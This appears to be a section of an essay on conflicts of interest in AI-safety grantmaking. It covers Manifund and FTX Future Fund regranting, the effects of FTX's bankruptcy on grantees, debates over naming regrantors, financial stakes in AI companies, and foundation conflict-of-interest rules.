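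Manifund's online form has a field for conflicts of interest. In one write-up, Hubinger entered "None" for a grant to an independent researcher and mentioned that someone he trusted had recommended it. Readers can't tell whether that person had a tie to the researcher, because the field covers only the regrantor. No one but the regrantor decides how serious a declared conflict is. Dan Hendrycks's $250,000 grant to a publication at the organisation he directs went ahead, although everybody could see the connection.

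### The FTX Future Fund's regranting

The FTX Future Fund, which ran the largest regranting programme so far, kept its regrantors' names secret. The fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and hoped to spend $100 million to $1 billion in its first year. According to *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, the programme began with 21 regrantors, who typically had $250,000 to a few million dollars to give away within about six months. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, usually within 72 hours. They were less likely to approve grants to organisations that other effective altruist funders already supported.

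By June 2022, the Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them. At least 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) compared regranting with the fund's two other methods.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | $11M |
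| Open call (over 1,700 applications) | 69 | $26M | $377,000 | $5M |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | $5M |

Eleven of the regrants accounted for $23 million. The largest was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models, and another $1 million bought a stake in Manifold Markets. The 110 grants of less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million, and more than twenty of these paid for university students' summer projects, mostly in AI safety. One regrantor found a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to fund the student's work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, before the student's offer from a law firm expired. The open call also led to grants for speculative work, including $1.5 million for alignment theory in Cornell's mathematics department.

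The staff liked regranting best of the methods they had tested. They would not have known about most of the projects otherwise, and it took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. They also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. So only about $6 million of the $31 million depended on trusting a regrantor's judgement. The rest depended on someone noticing the project, and that person's ties to the grantee are less worrying if somebody else then checks the case for funding it.

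The Future Fund paid its regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the projects they had started. Paying for volume encourages regrantors to make grants when waiting would be better. Tying pay to the fund's later support also rewards them for predicting what its staff will like, or for lobbying the staff. The incentive to make grants can't have been overwhelming, though, since more than half of the regrantors had made none by June.

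The fund had also partly randomised who got a budget and who could only make recommendations. A reader of the update suggested using this to study what makes a good grantmaker. Such a study would have provided some of the best evidence available on regranting. The staff had planned a systematic review for October, the month before FTX went bankrupt.

### When the donor fails

On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes what happened to Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. The fund had promised him $158,000 but had not yet paid it. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money, but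 he couldn't and left the next day.

People who had already received their grants worried about having to repay them. Under American bankruptcy law, a court could order the return of payments that FTX had made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. By April 2023 a lawyer at one firm had heard from about a dozen grantees, whose grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. Others wondered whether they should keep money that might have come from defrauded customers.

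FTX's new managers recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them, according to Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, an update from Open Philanthropy's legal team. The managers' lawyers decided the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demands. The main deadline for claims passed in November 2024, but a grantee in New Zealand commented on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that a six-year limit might apply there.

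Other funders helped some of those affected. Nonlinear offered emergency grants of less than $10,000, and Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 for individuals' career plans. Open Philanthropy said in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* that it would judge the applications by its usual standard, so a promise from the Future Fund didn't guarantee its support.

Although the donor bears the loss when a project funded by an ordinary grant fails, the grantee bears it when the donor runs out of money. Checking the ties between regrantors and grantees does not protect grantees from that risk. Retroactive funding would leave researchers worse off in such a case, because they would have finished the work before learning that nobody could pay.

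### Should regrantors be named?

The Future Fund published many of its regrants but declined to publish the list of regrantors. Readers of Beckstead and colleagues' update mostly defended the decision. Jeff Kaufman expected applicants to overwhelm anyone on a public list. Ryan Carey thought a list would make the system easy to game. He also thought it would worsen the unilateralist's curse by helping people with harmful projects find the one regrantor willing to fund them. Another reader imagined an applicant studying a regrantor's entire blog to write the perfect proposal, and worried that regrantors would start to suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money.

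The same reader listed nepotism and weak accountability among the downsides of secrecy, but thought they were smaller, partly because outsiders had been able to use the open call. By then the fund had no plans for another open call in the next few months, so people who knew no regrantors had lost their main way to seek funding.

Young (2026) reopened the question in November 2026 in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worried that a similar period of loose regranting might be starting. Young, one of Lightcone Commons' evaluators, had heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors, and at least one story of a regrantor choosing grantees they found attractive. Young named nobody and gave no evidence, so these second-hand allegations don't establish how common such behaviour was, or that it happened at all.

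Austin Chen replied that the larger errors were probably omissions. He respected the reasons for keeping the regrantors' names private but suspected that it "maybe didn't really work". If the story about friends is true, he is right, because the names were hidden only from strangers, while the people closest to the regrantors knew whom to impress.

Manifund, by contrast, names its regrantors. It thinks public comments from Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus's case with SFF. Such comments are useful if other funders know about the commenter's ties to the grantee. If they don't, they may mistake a mentor's praise for an independent opinion, and one person's bias can then influence several grants.

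On balance, naming regrantors publicly seems better, at least once a grant has been made. A programme worried about applicants pestering regrantors could keep its list private and name the regrantor behind each grant when it pays. Applicants would gradually work out who the active regrantors were, but by then there would be a record to judge them by. SFF's 2026 round was only partly transparent, since two of its twelve evaluators remained anonymous.

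### Interests in the money itself

A financial interest can affect a funder's whole view of what is worth supporting, while a friendship affects one grant at a time. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and some now have enough money to donate themselves.

Regrantors who work at AI companies may fund organizations that later test their employers' models, as happened with Apollo Research. Three regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 in the second half of 2023, and two of them, Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic. Apollo has since tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI before release. One reason Hume gave on Manifund for his grant was that the founders' earlier research had helped Anthropic's own. Apollo already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and there is no sign that the regrants made its tests less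 rigorous.

Regrantors with a financial stake in an AI company are more likely to cause problems through the grants they don't make than through the ones they do. An Anthropic employee might sincerely believe that a campaign to halt AI development, or a study arguing that the company's safety plan can't work, is a poor use of money. That belief might be right, but the employee's shares might also have influenced it. A conflict-of-interest field on a grant form won't reveal this, because regrantors don't fill in the form for projects they decide not to fund.

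Charities can acquire a similar interest. Suppose a research group spends $2 million a year and a donor gives it $6 million in AI shares. If the share price halves, three years of funding shrink to eighteen months. The group can avoid this risk by selling the shares as soon as it is allowed to, but it can't sell a promise of future gifts. A group that counts on such promises therefore has reason to want AI companies to prosper and to stay on good terms with their employees.

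### Fees and platforms

Lightcone Commons' evaluators earn the same 2% whether they recommend a friend or a stranger, so the fee doesn't encourage favouritism. But like the Future Fund's payments for volume, it rewards spending over waiting. Funders can see Lightcone Commons' records of the evaluators' recommendations, which should help them notice anyone who approves too much, provided that someone checks how the grants turned out.

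The platform's operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, would receive at most $1.35 million from its 3% fee on the first round, and it waived its fees for the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightcone also depends on donations for its own work. Manifund's regrantors gave it $135,000 in the 2025 cycle, and the Future Fund's staff had given it $2 million in 2022. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone and is one of the platform's fifteen evaluators. Evaluators may recommend any organisation, so they could recommend Lightcone, which recruited them. Another evaluator, Lowe Lundin, heads the Transformative AI Fund, which may be considering some of the same applicants.

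None of this is improper, and funders can see most of the evaluations before they commit money. But people who build funding platforms often have other projects that need funding. Chen, for instance, helped set up Manifund and also gives away money on it as a regrantor.

Young wants stronger reporting of conflicts of interest at Lightcone, and suggested a betting market on whether evaluators would fail to declare a conflict that people later judged important. Young proposed running it on Manifold Markets, which has itself won $275,000 through Lightcone. Young would also welcome applications from investigative journalists, and thinks Open Philanthropy should have paid for an investigation of Bankman-Fried, and of its own donors, before 2022. A journalist who needs another grant next year may be less critical of the people who award it, so such a grant would have to be long and paid up front.

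Chen would like an "AI safety court" to publish verdicts and reasons that organisations could consult before admitting someone to an event or programme. This could be fairer than relying on rumour, particularly for the person accused. But it would need judges whom both sides accepted as impartial, and the field has trouble finding such judges even for research proposals.

### Keeping the money at a distance

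When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in an AI or biosecurity company, by default they donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from a company their policy grants might affect. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Pollard cites a spokesperson as saying that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025. The non-profit's name isn't public, so it's hard for outsiders to see who benefits if the shares rise.

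The donation rule is a strong safeguard against personal gain but a weaker one against other motives. It leaves a malaria charity holding shares in AI start-ups. That charity doesn't decide who gets money for AI safety, but Coefficient gives heavily to global health, so a rising share price would still help a cause it supports. Coefficient's staff will also want the companies they picked to succeed.

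The Astralis Foundation goes further on the donor side by refusing donations from major AI companies and their employees. It also pools money from well over a dozen donors so that none dominates. This protects its freedom to support critics of the companies, but it means turning away many of the field's richest new donors. Astralis had still mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so a fund of that size can evidently operate without them. As Manifund describes it, the ban covers employees but not investors, who may have just as much to lose from regulation.

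Recusal is the usual remedy for personal ties, but it can lose a lot of expertise when there are few judges. If only four people can assess a theory and three of them have worked with its author, recusing those three leaves the decision to one person. Under Wise's compromise, the three give their opinions but don't vote, so less of their knowledge is lost. This works best when the remaining judge knows about the ties and can discount the praise accordingly.

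### Judges and buyers of finished work

Prize judges face the same conflicts, and some contests have barred people close to the organizers from winning. Holden Karnofsky, for example, couldn't collect an ELK prize because he sat on ARC's board. A judge's own ideas are harder to exclude. Max Harms, who has his own theory of corrigibility, chose the winners of the corrigibility prizes alone, so a rival theorist might reasonably wonder how a paper attacking that theory would fare. But someone with no opinion on the subject probably couldn't judge the papers.

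Outsiders can read finished work, which makes it easier to check whether a prize was awarded fairly. If a judge gives a prize to a former student, anyone can compare the winning paper with the losing papers that were published. With grants, nobody can compare the results of two research plans if only one was funded.

Impact certificates add financial conflicts of interest to the personal ones. If a member of the foundation's staff quietly owned a tenth of Maya's certificate, approving the $500,000 purchase would earn that person $50,000. Omar might also sell a share cheaply to a respected researcher, whose enthusiasm could then influence the foundation. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy counts impact certificates among the personal investments covered by its internal rules, along with individual stocks and bets on elections. In a market with many small retroactive funders, each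 funder would need such a rule, and the market would need a public register of who owns each certificate.

### Foundations: stricter rules and larger grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has the most detailed published rules of any funder discussed here. Its grant investigators keep a list of personal and professional ties that might overlap with their grants, including family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they have mentored, and update it at least once a year. Its lawyers then decide which ties matter, and can require the investigator to tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or step aside. Under these rules, Hubinger would have had to list Hoogland, and someone else would have decided whether Hubinger could handle the grant.

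The lists are internal, however. A member of the public can read the reasons for a $5,000 grant on Manifund and see whether the regrantor declared a tie, but can't do the same for most of Coefficient's grants. Even if every one of Manifund's regrants had gone to a friend, the field would have lost far less money than from one biased decision on the scale of the Resolution grant. There is no evidence of bias in that grant, but outsiders have very little information to check it with.

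The OpenAI Foundation has a more obvious conflict, since its wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, leads the foundation's AI resilience team, which covers the safety of AI models. A researcher whose results would embarrass OpenAI could hardly be sure of a fair hearing, even though Zaremba knows the subject and the team may fund excellent work. Without a published list of grants, outsiders cannot see whether the foundation has funded any of the company's critics.
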